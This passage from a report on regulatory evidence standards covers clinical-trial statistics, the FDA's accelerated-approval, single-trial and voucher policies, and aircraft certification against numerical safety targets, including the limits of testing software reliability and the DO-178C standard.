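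Boards can also stop a trial too early. If a drug has no effect and the board tests the data five times, each time with a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect, the chance of at least one wrong result is about 14%. Statisticians therefore require much stronger evidence at the early looks. Boards often accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, because a late warning hurts patients more than a false one.

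### How many drugs get through

The *New Clinical Development Success Rates 2011-2020 Report* from BIO, the American biotechnology industry's trade association, covers 9,704 development programmes at 1,779 companies. Each programme is one drug for one disease, so the same drug can appear more than once.

| Step | Share that moved on | Remaining from 1,000 that entered phase 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 to phase 2 | 52.0% | 520 |
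| Phase 2 to phase 3 | 28.9% | 150 |
| Phase 3 to marketing application | 57.8% | 87 |
| Application to approval | 90.6% | 79 |

Multiplying the four shares gives 0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 ≈ 0.079, or about one programme in thirteen. A more recent analysis of 14 large drug companies, covering 2018 to 2022, found a rate of 10.8%, or about one in nine. Large companies may choose or buy better candidates, so the higher rate isn't good evidence of improvement.

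Phase 2 has the lowest success rate. Many drugs that people can tolerate turn out not to work, or not well enough to be worth pursuing.

Only about 8 of the 921 failures come after the company has applied for approval. The FDA's veto also contributes to earlier failures, because companies drop drugs they expect the agency to refuse. They also drop drugs for commercial reasons, so some of the 921 may have been good medicines that nobody thought would be profitable.

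On the same figures, testing in stages also exposes fewer people to experimental drugs. Suppose phase 1 takes 50 people, phase 2 takes 200 and phase 3 takes 2,000. Testing 1,000 candidates in sequence requires 50,000 + 104,000 + 300,000 = 454,000 participants. Putting all 1,000 straight into phase 3 would require 2 million, most of them in trials of drugs that would fail.

### Testing time and review time

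In the 2011–2020 data, medicines took an average of about ten and a half years to go from the start of phase 1 to approval, including a little over one year for the regulator's review. Dario Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives a shorter typical time of seven to eight years for the regulatory pipeline in the United States and Europe.

On either figure, testing takes up most of the time. The FDA's ten-month target for a review is about a ninth of Amodei's estimate, and the wait at the start is only 30 days. Halving the review time would therefore save about five months, while saving years would require shorter or fewer trials. That is hard when researchers have to find thousands of suitable patients and then wait to see whether they get better.

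### The rule of three

Even a large, well-run trial can miss a rare harm. Suppose a drug injures a fraction p of the people who take it, and n people take it in a trial. Each escapes injury with probability 1 − p, so the chance that nobody is injured is (1 − p)ⁿ.

Now suppose that the trial ends with no injuries. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, statisticians set the probability at 5%:

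(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If a particular harm appears in none of n people, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 60 people in phase 1 with no cases, the harm could still affect up to one person in 20. The bound falls to one in 100 after 300 people and one in 1,000 after 3,000.

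A harm that affects one patient in 10,000 is well below that last bound, but it would injure about 100 people if a million took the drug. A trial of 3,000 patients would have about a 74% chance of seeing no cases. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, researchers would need about 30,000 patients.

In practice, trials are somewhat worse at detecting rare harms than this suggests. Only patients who take the drug count towards n, so a trial of 3,000 people in which half receive a placebo has an n of 1,500. One case is also rarely enough to raise suspicion. For example, a single extra heart attack among thousands of middle-aged patients will look like bad luck. And a one-year trial cannot detect injuries that take five years to develop, which is one reason why regulators keep collecting evidence after approval.

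### What AI has changed by 2026

So far, AI has changed how companies find drug candidates more than how they test them. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. The company still had to take the drug through the usual trial phases. In 2025 it reported a phase 2 trial with 71 patients, in which those on the highest dose gained some lung capacity on average while those on placebo lost some. This is encouraging, but in a trial that small, chance could have had a large effect on the result.

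The IQVIA Institute, part of a company that runs trials for drug makers, found early evidence in its 2026 report on research trends that AI-enabled programmes at emerging companies succeed more often. Companies that adopt AI may also differ in other ways, so it is too soon to attribute the whole difference to AI. If AI doubled the phase 2 success rate and changed nothing else, about one programme in six would reach approval, twice the current share.

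Simulation could also replace some of the tests. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to reduce animal testing for antibodies and some other drugs, relying more on computer models and human cells. TGN1412 is a fair argument for this, since tests in monkeys wrongly suggested it was safe. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants regulators to go further and set standards now for accepting AI predictions of toxicity, AI-assisted choice of doses, and "synthetic" control groups that reduce the need to recruit real patients. He expects these methods to work soon, and his company would benefit from such standards, but his proposals don't show that the trial phases have already changed.

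Amodei also expects AI to produce drugs with larger effects, which researchers could test in smaller trials. Smaller trials could still show that such drugs work, because the number of patients needed to detect an effect falls roughly with the square of its size. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. But the rule of three depends only on the number of patients treated, so cutting a trial from 3,000 treated patients to 750 raises the upper bound on the rate of an unseen harm from one in 1,000 to one in 250. Synthetic control groups avoid this problem because they replace only patients who would not have taken the drug. When a trial shrinks because the drug is very effective, regulators would have to accept more uncertainty about rare harms or ask for extra patients solely to detect them.

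## How much evidence is enough to approve

No trial can rule out every mistake, so a regulator has to decide how large a chance of error to accept. The right level depends on how much each kind of mistake would harm patients, which differs greatly between a hay fever remedy and a drug for a fatal cancer.

### Putting a price on each mistake

Suppose that a drug either works or is useless and has side effects. The regulator approves it if its trial result clears a cut-off. The expected loss from any cut-off is

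L = π × α × C₁ + (1 − π) × β × C₂

Here π is the chance, before the trial, that the drug is useless. The false-approval rate, α, is the share of useless drugs that meet the cut-off, and C₁ is the harm from approving one. The false-rejection rate, β, is the share of working drugs that fail to meet the cut-off, and C₂ is the harm from rejecting one.

For a trial of a given size, the regulator can lower one error rate only by raising the other. Suppose a strict cut-off passes 2.5% of useless drugs and rejects 10% of working ones, while a looser cut-off in the same trial passes 10% and rejects 2.5%. Suppose also that half of all candidates work and that approving a useless drug does 100 units of harm. Rejecting a working drug does 25 units of harm if it treats hay fever, because patients have other remedies, and 1,000 units if it treats cancer.

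| Disease | Expected loss, strict cut-off | Expected loss, loose cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Hay fever | 1.25 + 1.25 = 2.5 | 5 + 0.3 = 5.3 |
| Fatal cancer | 1.25 + 50 = 51.25 | 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 |

The strict cut-off is better for hay fever and the loose one for cancer, even though the trials are identical.

It is also possible to find the best cut-off exactly. Statisticians express a trial result as a number of standard errors, so that a useless drug scores 0 on average and a working one scores some larger number Δ, here about 3.24. Raising the cut-off λ slightly prevents some false approvals and causes some false rejections. At the best cut-off these two effects balance, which gives

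λ = Δ/2 − ln(R)/Δ, where R = (1 − π)C₂ / (πC₁)

If the two mistakes matter equally, R is 1 and the cut-off lies halfway between the two averages. For hay fever, R is 0.25 and the best false-approval rate is about 2%, close to the customary 2.5%. For the cancer, R is 10 and the best rate is about 18%.

The result for cancer depends heavily on the assumption that half of the candidates work. If only one in ten worked, the best false-approval rate would fall to about 6%, because most of the drugs approved under a loose cut-off would be useless.

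### The two-trial standard

For decades the FDA usually expected two successful pivotal trials, the main trials used to support an approval. The 1962 law refers to "investigations" in the plural, but Berry Consultants, a firm that designs clinical trials, describes the two-trial standard as an expectation that became firmer through practice, not a strict legal requirement.

Each trial normally had to meet a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, meaning that a useless drug would appear to work by chance in one trial out of 40. If the two trials are independent, the probability that a useless drug passes both is 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600.

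Requiring a second trial also means rejecting more good drugs. If a working drug has a 90% chance of passing each trial, it has an 81% chance of passing both, so the share of working drugs rejected rises from 10% to 19%. A single trial with as many patients as the two combined, and a cut-off that passes one useless drug in 1,600, would reject only about 9% of working drugs. On statistical grounds alone, one large trial is therefore better than two smaller ones.

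The reason for a second trial is to guard against errors other than bad luck. If a trial measures symptoms in a way that favours the drug, recruiting more patients won't remove the bias. Neither will a second trial with the same flaw, and the figure of one in 1,600 no longer holds because the errors are not independent. *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), an FDA draft that otherwise makes single trials easier to use, still accepts that two trials of different design may be more persuasive, because a hidden flaw is less likely to affect both.

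### Error rates for 25 diseases

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) applies this kind of calculation to 25 of the most lethal diseases in the United States. The 2015 working paper of the same title, by Montazerhodjat and Lo, gives the method in detail.

The harm done by rejecting a working drug depends on the severity of the disease. The researchers measured this severity by adding the deaths from a disease in 2010 to the years that people lived with disability because of it, weighted by how bad the disability was. They then divided the total by the number of people who had the disease or died from it. The result runs from near 0 for a trivial illness to 1 for one that kills everyone who has it. They calculated the harm from side effects in the same way, using data on injuries caused by medical treatment, and applied the result, 0.07, to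 every drug. They assumed an even chance that a drug works.

The formula also includes losses during the trial. Volunteers may suffer side effects from a useless drug, and recruiting more of them delays a working drug for everyone else. The method therefore sets the size of the trial as well as the cut-off.

| Disease | Severity | Best false-approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
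| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

These figures come from the working paper. The published version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. Both versions conclude that the usual 2.5% is too strict for the deadliest diseases and too lenient for milder ones.

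However, 2.5% is the standard for one trial. A drug that has to pass two trials faces a combined rate of 0.0625%, far below the lowest rate in the study, 1.1% for chronic kidney disease. Under the study's assumptions, the two-trial standard was too strict for all 25 diseases.

The best false-approval rate depends heavily on assumptions such as how likely a drug is to work. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that raising the assumed chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50% to 60% moves the best rate from 27.9% to 51.2%. A rate above 50% puts the approval cut-off below zero, so the regulator would approve some drugs whose patients did slightly worse than the control group, which few regulators would defend in public.

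The study probably also overstates the harm of rejecting a drug that works. It sets that harm equal to the whole burden of the disease, as though the drug were a cure, but its trials are designed to detect an effect of only an eighth of a standard deviation, which is small. If a pancreatic cancer drug removed a tenth of the burden, the best false-approval rate for a trial of the same size would fall to about 8%. That is still well above 2.5%, so the study supports leniency towards drugs for fatal diseases, but much less strongly.

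A single severity figure also hides differences between patients. Prostate cancer gets a low severity score partly because many men live with it for years, but a man whose tumour has spread and stopped responding to treatment is in a position closer to that of someone with pancreatic cancer. Side effects should presumably also carry more weight for a toxic chemotherapy than for a mild pill. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that patients, doctors and others advise the FDA on these weights, while the agency keeps the final decision.

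### Accelerated approval

A regulator can also save time by accepting a different kind of evidence. Under accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992, a company can sell a drug for a serious condition based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that researchers expect to predict a benefit to patients. Tumour shrinkage, for example, can stand in for longer survival. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients do benefit.

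The law still requires substantial evidence that the drug affects the surrogate. Most of the extra uncertainty is about whether that effect helps patients. Suppose a trial makes doctors 95% sure that a drug shrinks tumours, and drugs that shrink these tumours prolong life 60% of the time. The chance that this drug prolongs life by shrinking them is then 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%. A larger trial can raise the first figure but not the second. The drug torcetrapib, for example, improved patients' cholesterol levels but did not prolong their lives.

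Accelerated approval has brought patients valuable drugs years earlier, including early HIV treatments and the leukaemia drug imatinib, but the confirmatory trials are often late. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that 104 of the 278 applications granted accelerated approval still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of those 104 had missed at least one planned completion date.

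Many finished trials are disappointing too. Of 46 cancer uses that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017, only 20 had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial by 2023. But the FDA had converted 29 to ordinary approval, sometimes based on another surrogate, such as the time before a tumour grew. The scheme is meant to accept more false approvals in exchange for fewer false rejections, so some failures are expected, but the exchange is worth much less if treatments that fail stay on sale for years.

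In June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval to aducanumab, Biogen's antibody for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two identical phase 3 trials in 2019 because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. Once more data came in, one trial showed that patients on the high dose declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, while the other showed no benefit. None of the FDA's outside advisers voted that the evidence was sufficient, and three resigned after the approval. The FDA approved the drug because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, which the agency judged reasonably likely to help them.

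Biogen initially charged about $56,000 a year for aducanumab. In the trials, about 40% of patients on the high dose had brain swelling or small bleeds, though many had no symptoms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, largely restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024, citing its priorities rather than safety or effectiveness, and ended the confirmatory trial before it could show whether the drug worked. Removing amyloid may still be a useful surrogate, because a related antibody, lecanemab, modestly slowed decline in a large trial and won ordinary approval in 2023.

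In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The agency must set conditions for the trial, such as enrolment targets, and companies must report on progress every 180 days. Congress also made it illegal for a company not to pursue its trial diligently, and gave the FDA a quicker procedure for withdrawing a drug if the trial fails. Under the old procedure, the agency took about three and a half years to remove Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, after its confirmatory trial failed in 2019.

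### One pivotal trial

In a February 2026 *New England Journal of Medicine* article on the two-trial standard, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary and his deputy Vinay Prasad announced that "a one-trial requirement will be the FDA's new default standard" (quoted in Wiedemann 2026).

Since 1997 the law has allowed the FDA to accept one good trial together with "confirmatory evidence" from other sources, and about 37% of the drug uses it approved from 2005 to 2012 were based on a single pivotal trial. A cancer-drug developer quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* had not run two trials for an approval since the 1990s. The FDA's new one-trial policy matters more in fields where two trials were still normal.

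The agency's draft guidance of June 2026 is more cautious than the announcement. It describes two main ways for companies to rely on a single trial. An adequate trial can be enough if the company also has strong confirmatory evidence, normally from other controlled trials, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease or of similar drugs. Without such evidence, the trial must be highly persuasive, with a meaningful result such as fewer deaths, consistent findings across groups of patients and little missing data. Early studies of the drug may then be enough to confirm the result.

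The draft also adjusts the cut-off in much the same way as the expected-loss formula. If scientists understand a disease poorly and have little reason to expect a drug to work, a 2.5% error rate may be too lenient. For severe diseases without good treatments, the FDA may accept a higher rate after considering the consequences of both kinds of mistake. But the draft gives no values for the losses or probabilities, so a company still has to negotiate the rate with its reviewers.

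When approval rests on a single trial, the share of approvals that are mistakes depends heavily on the prior chance that a drug works. Suppose 1,000 drugs enter pivotal trials and 100 work. With a 2.5% false-positive rate, about 22 of the 900 useless drugs pass, along with 90 of the 100 that work, so roughly one approval in five is a mistake. If 500 of the 1,000 work, fewer than 3% of approvals are mistakes. If each drug must pass two such trials, the share is below 1% in both cases.

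Supporters expect the FDA's single-trial default policy to cut the cost of late-stage trials and get useful drugs to patients sooner. Makary and Prasad argue that modern methods let companies and the FDA put their effort into one excellent trial, according to BioPharma Dive. Investment analysts quoted in BioSpace's *It's Official* thought the policy could also improve drugs' chances of approval. BioCentury's *FDA's prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) doubts that it will bring the surge in drug development that Makary predicted.

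Former senior FDA officials objected to how the agency developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, 2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter expects that reviewers may now have to justify asking for a second trial (*FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026). Berry Consultants credits the old standard with keeping false claims rare, noting that the FDA seldom has to remove a drug because it does not work. The rarity of removals is only moderate evidence, since companies have little reason to keep testing whether an approved drug works.

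A lower standard of evidence could also change which drugs companies choose to test. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) models companies that profit from approval even if a drug is ineffective, and assumes that phase 3 costs $50 million. At that cost, a company would gain on average from testing a drug it knew was useless if a single trial had a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing it and approval were worth more than $2 billion ($50 million / 0.025). If that chance were one in 1,600, approval would have to be worth more than $80 billion. Lawsuits, insurers and the risk to a company's reputation also discourage such gambles, but the approval standard still partly determines how likely a tested drug is to work, so regulators can't treat that likelihood as fixed.

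The June draft does not bind the FDA or companies and leaves the legal standard unchanged. It also warns that a trial large enough to show that a drug works may be too small or too short to show that it is safe. A company that drops its second trial also loses the safety data that trial would have provided.

### Priority vouchers

In June 2025, the FDA announced another change, intended to shorten its own reviews. Under the *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, it aims to review selected drugs in one to two months, compared with six months or more in its other priority programmes. A drug can qualify by meeting a large medical need, but also by being affordable or made in the United States. The agency says that its standards for safety and effectiveness are unchanged and that reviewers can take longer if they need to. It had listed nine approvals under the programme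 by mid-July 2026.

Shortening a review by several months benefits patients if the drug works. Reviewers see the same trials either way, but a shorter review gives them less time to find flaws in those trials. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, wants the FDA to end the programme for this reason and because it fears political influence. CSPI (2026) found that ten of the 22 vouchers had gone to drugs from companies that had made pricing deals with the White House, and could find no stated reason for 13 of the awards. In April 2026 President Trump ordered the FDA to grant vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and the agency announced three such awards six days later.

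CSPI also calculated that the first seven approvals came an average of 102 days after the FDA announced the vouchers. This is a poor measure of how long the reviews took, because the count starts at the announcement rather than when the company applied. One approval came only three days after the announcement. The programme did not guarantee approval, since CSPI lists one drug, bitopertin, as turned down.

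Industry groups wanted clearer rules, and some commenters doubted that the FDA had the legal authority to run the programme (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program*). By November the FDA had reportedly shelved it. The agency had awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May, though the health department maintained that the pilot was continuing (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*).

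### Therapies for a handful of patients

Some treatments can't be tested in a conventional trial. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing therapy that they and their colleagues had designed for his mutation. They could not compare hundreds of treated patients with hundreds on placebo, because the therapy was for one child.

In February 2026, the FDA proposed a way to judge individualized therapies in its draft *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*. A company must identify the specific genetic or molecular fault that causes a disease and make a therapy that acts directly on it, according to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026). In an earlier article, published in 2025, Prasad and Makary also wanted evidence that the therapy had reached or edited its target, and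 that patients improved compared with the known course of the disease. The draft does not create a new approval pathway, and the usual legal standards apply, according to McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies*.

Knowing how a drug works raises the probability, in the formula, that it will be effective, before anyone has taken it. This is reasonable when one faulty gene causes a disease and doctors can check that they have corrected it. If untreated children nearly always die, even a few survivors among treated children are strong evidence. The argument is weaker for common diseases with many causes, where plausible mechanisms have often misled researchers. Arnold & Porter notes that the FDA has not made clear how far companies can use such evidence beyond individualised therapies.

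Knowing how a therapy works is also little help in judging the risk of unexpected harm. If five patients take it and none is injured, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate is still about 45%. Parents of a dying child may sensibly accept that uncertainty, but such limited evidence would be a poor basis for treating thousands of people with a milder disease.

### Harms that nobody can list

To use the expected-loss formula, a regulator must name the possible harms and give them at least rough probabilities. This is often possible for medicines. Carpenter and Ezell point out that reviewers usually know where to look for harm, and give liver damage as an example. Many drugs strain the liver, so researchers have developed detailed measurements and statistics for that risk.

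Economists call it Knightian uncertainty when people cannot assign such probabilities. The formula is then of little use, because the answer can depend entirely on a guess. Suppose that approving the cancer drug in the first example also carried a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster with a loss of a million units. The expected loss from the disaster would be 1,000 units, as much as the loss from rejecting a working drug, so the regulator would do best to refuse every such drug. If the chance were one in a million, the disaster would add only one unit to the expected loss, and the loose cut-off would still be the better choice. Researchers could not distinguish these two probabilities with a trial of ordinary size, even if they had thought to look for the disaster.

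## Certifying aircraft against a numerical safety target

Aviation regulators limit each type of system failure that could kill the people on board an airliner to about one occurrence in a billion flight hours. Nobody can fly a prototype long enough to measure a rate that low, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts. This method doesn't work for software, so regulators control how engineers develop it instead.

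### From application to certificate

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides certification into seven phases. The manufacturer first briefs the agency on its design and applies for two certificates, a type certificate for the design and a production certificate for the factory.

The FAA then sets the certification basis, the list of requirements that the aircraft must meet. Under the eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, a new type normally has to meet the rules in force on the date of application. An application for an airliner lasts five years unless the FAA agrees to a longer period. If the project overruns, the maker must apply again or meet the rules in force on a later date.

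Next, the maker writes certification plans that state how it will show that the design meets each requirement. This means of compliance can be a calculation, a simulation, an inspection or a test. For example, an airliner's wing must hold for three seconds under one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and makers often show this by bending a real wing in a rig. The FAA reviews the plans before the tests, which makes it harder for either side to change the criteria once the results are in. *Certified Safe* proposes a similar certification basis and plan for each frontier AI model, and lists writing specific, testable requirements as one of the main difficulties.

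Before the FAA tests an aircraft, the maker must show that the prototype matches the drawings, complete the ground tests and submit a report on its own flight tests. It may not change the aircraft between these checks and the FAA's tests without permission. The agency then issues a Type Inspection Authorization, and its pilots evaluate the aircraft. The FAA's *Order 8110.4C* (2005) defines flight tests broadly, including a pilot's check of the cockpit lighting in a dark hangar. Agency staff, or company employees acting on the agency's behalf, check the evidence for each requirement.

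A maker that meets the requirements is entitled to a type certificate. The FAA does not consider whether the aircraft is better than existing ones or whether airlines need it. The FAA must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe, however, so it can still refuse a design that meets every listed requirement.

The type certificate covers only the design. The manufacturer needs a production certificate to build the aircraft in series, and the FAA examines its quality system and control of suppliers before issuing one. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. Drug regulators also inspect factories but do not certify individual pills.

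### Special conditions

Written requirements can only cover features that somebody foresaw. If a design has a novel feature that the rules don't adequately address, the FAA writes special conditions for it, which must provide safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. For a class of aircraft without its own rules, such as airships, the agency can assemble a certification basis from parts of other rules or write new criteria.

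In 2007 the FAA issued special conditions for the large lithium-ion batteries in the Boeing 787, because its existing rules were written for older types of battery that were less likely to catch fire. Boeing estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 two batteries failed within ten days, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of a failure by then would have been at most 1%. The FAA grounded the aircraft until Boeing had redesigned the battery and enclosed it in a steel box vented to the outside.

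Nobody died, but the case shows a weakness of special conditions. The FAA needs them where engineers have the least experience, so the failure rates used in the calculations are also the least reliable.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the target to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. The British regulator put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and estimated that failures in the design of aircraft systems caused about 10% of them. It reasoned that Concorde's systems should do no worse:

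10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, or one in 10 million

At first, this limit applied to all catastrophic system failures added together. But analysing every hazard in order to add them up proved impractical, so the regulator assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion

A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all flight controls, and can have many causes. The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982, and the numerical target has not changed since.

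All three inputs are round guesses from an era of smaller fleets. If airlines flew 5,000 aircraft of one type for 3,000 hours each a year over 30 years, they would log 450 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour would have about a 36% chance of occurring at least once. If the type had 100 such conditions, airlines could expect about 45 catastrophic failures.

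The accident record is much better than that, presumably because most failure conditions are much less likely than the limit allows. The FAA also says the number is not a goal for the accident rate. If experience indicates that a catastrophic failure can happen, a calculated rate of one in a billion is not enough to pass.

### Severity classes

The limit depends on how bad the failure would be:

| Class | Typical effect | Allowed rate per flight hour |
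|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to be relied on | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

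Makers do not have to calculate a rate for minor failures, because the FAA accepts that ordinary industry practice meets the limit. A failure with no effect on safety, such as a broken entertainment screen, has no limit. The limit for a catastrophic failure is approximate, so the agency can accept a calculated rate of three in a billion.

Engineers assign the classes early in the design. For each function of the aircraft, they ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked wrongly. This takes judgement, and a mistake affects everything that follows. If engineers class a catastrophic failure as hazardous, they allow it to happen 100 times as often as they should. The class can also depend on how quickly they expect pilots to notice a fault and respond, and the FAA does not think anyone can yet calculate the rate of pilot error.

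The rules also forbid designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Even if a maker claims that a valve is extremely reliable, it must design the aircraft so that people survive if the valve fails, which usually means adding a backup.

### Common-cause failure

Suppose that an aircraft has two channels that can each move the rudder, and that losing both would be catastrophic. Each channel fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is

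10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

or one in 10 billion, which is ten times better than the target. Engineers can measure the failure rate of each channel on a test bench, so two modest and well-supported numbers produce one that nobody could have measured directly.

Now suppose that 1% of failures have a cause that disables both channels at once, such as a fire or the loss of a shared power supply. These failures alone occur at a rate of

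0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷

or one in 10 million hours. The design now misses the target by a factor of 100. To meet it, fewer than one failure in 10,000 could have a common cause. A third channel would not help if the same fire could disable all three.

In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa. The aircraft had three separate hydraulic systems, but their pipes ran close together in the tail, and the debris disabled all of them. The pilots steered with the two remaining engines and crash-landed on a runway at Sioux City, and 112 of the 296 people on board died.

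The FAA expects aircraft makers to look for causes that could make several systems fail together, including damaged wiring, leaking fluids, maintenance errors and a sensor that supplies several systems. If a maker cannot show that two failures are independent, the agency treats them as a single failure, which must not be able to cause a catastrophe.

A backup can also fail without anyone noticing. If one of the two channels is a standby and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, a failed standby goes unnoticed for 500 hours on average. The rate at which the main channel fails while the standby is already dead is then about

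10⁻⁵ × (500 × 10⁻⁵) = 5 × 10⁻⁸

or 50 times the target. Mechanics would have to check the standby every 20 hours to bring the rate down to one in a billion. Some of the inspections that airlines must carry out come from calculations like this. Since 2024 the American rules have also required makers to eliminate such hidden failures where practical.

### Why testing cannot show that software is safe enough

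The rule of three from clinical trials implies that a maker would need about 3 billion hours without a failure to show a failure rate below one in a billion per hour. Even for an aircraft with a new type of turbine engine, the rules require only 300 hours of reliability test flights. Flying 300 hours without a failure is consistent with a true rate of one failure every 100 hours.

For hardware, engineers can get around this by testing parts separately and multiplying their failure probabilities. Software doesn't wear out. Its faults are there from the start and cause failures when particular inputs trigger them. Two computers running the same program will make the same mistake when they receive the same input, so the second computer doesn't protect against a bug.

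Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long testing would take if the allowed chance of failure were one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. One copy of the program would have to run for about 1.1 million years before testers could expect to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

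Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement does not save enough time. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% with the first bug to less than 0.1% with the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to find 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Another idea is to have separate teams write different versions of a program and let the versions vote. This would work if the versions failed independently, but an experiment John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported in 1986 found that they did not. When 27 versions of one program were given a million test inputs, several versions failed on the same input far more often than chance would explain, presumably because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. A companion paper, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical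 Software Reliability*, adds that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates. Testers would have to wait for joint failures, which are also too rare to observe in a practical amount of time.

Testing can show that some programs meet the target. On Butler and Finelli's figures, this would take 16 days for a program that handles one input a month, if each test took a tenth of a second, but a flight-control program handles at least ten inputs a second. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure reliability usefully in at least some cases. Because they can't do so in every case, standards are unlikely to require it, so a firm that only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

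### DO-178C

The aviation industry's answer is DO-178C, a 2011 standard from RTCA, an American standards body. The FAA accepts it as a way to show that software meets the rules. It sets no failure rate. Instead, it lists objectives for how a firm plans, writes, reviews and tests its software, and the number of objectives grows with the severity of a failure:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
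|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the program |
| D | Minor | 26 | The requirements only |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose a program allows reverse thrust after landing only if there is weight on the left wheels, there is weight on the right wheels and the pilot has pulled the lever. Level B requires only two tests of this decision, one in which reverse thrust comes on and one in which it does not. Level A requires at least four: one in which all three conditions are true, and one for each condition in which only that condition is false. Testing every combination would take eight. For a decision with ten conditions, level A requires at least 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024. The level A rule therefore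 finds many errors with a small fraction of the tests.

Programmers must also trace the code to written requirements. This helps reviewers find missing functions and code that no requirement calls for. At the higher levels, someone other than the author has to do many of the checks.

Critics object that following a good process does not prove that the product is good. No one has shown that completing 71 objectives produces software that fails less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood finds in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is "relatively modest". Ladkin (2005) thinks engineers should stop claiming ultra-low failure rates for software. In practice, aircraft makers mostly have. They calculate a failure rate for a flight computer's hardware but not for its software.

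The process also starts from the requirements, which may be wrong. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw with one set of main wheels touching down well before the other. The software blocked reverse thrust and the spoilers, wing panels that help slow an aircraft, for about nine seconds because the aircraft did not meet the software's conditions for being on the ground. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. It had landed too fast and with a tailwind, but the software had done what its requirements specified.

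Still, the record supports the process better than the theory behind it does. Airliners have flown hundreds of millions of hours with critical software written to DO-178C and its predecessors, and investigators have rarely blamed a fatal accident on code that departed from its requirements. This is good evidence that the process as a whole works for the kind of software aircraft makers have written so far, but much weaker evidence about which of its objectives matter or whether they would work for a different kind of software.

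### Extended twin-engine operations

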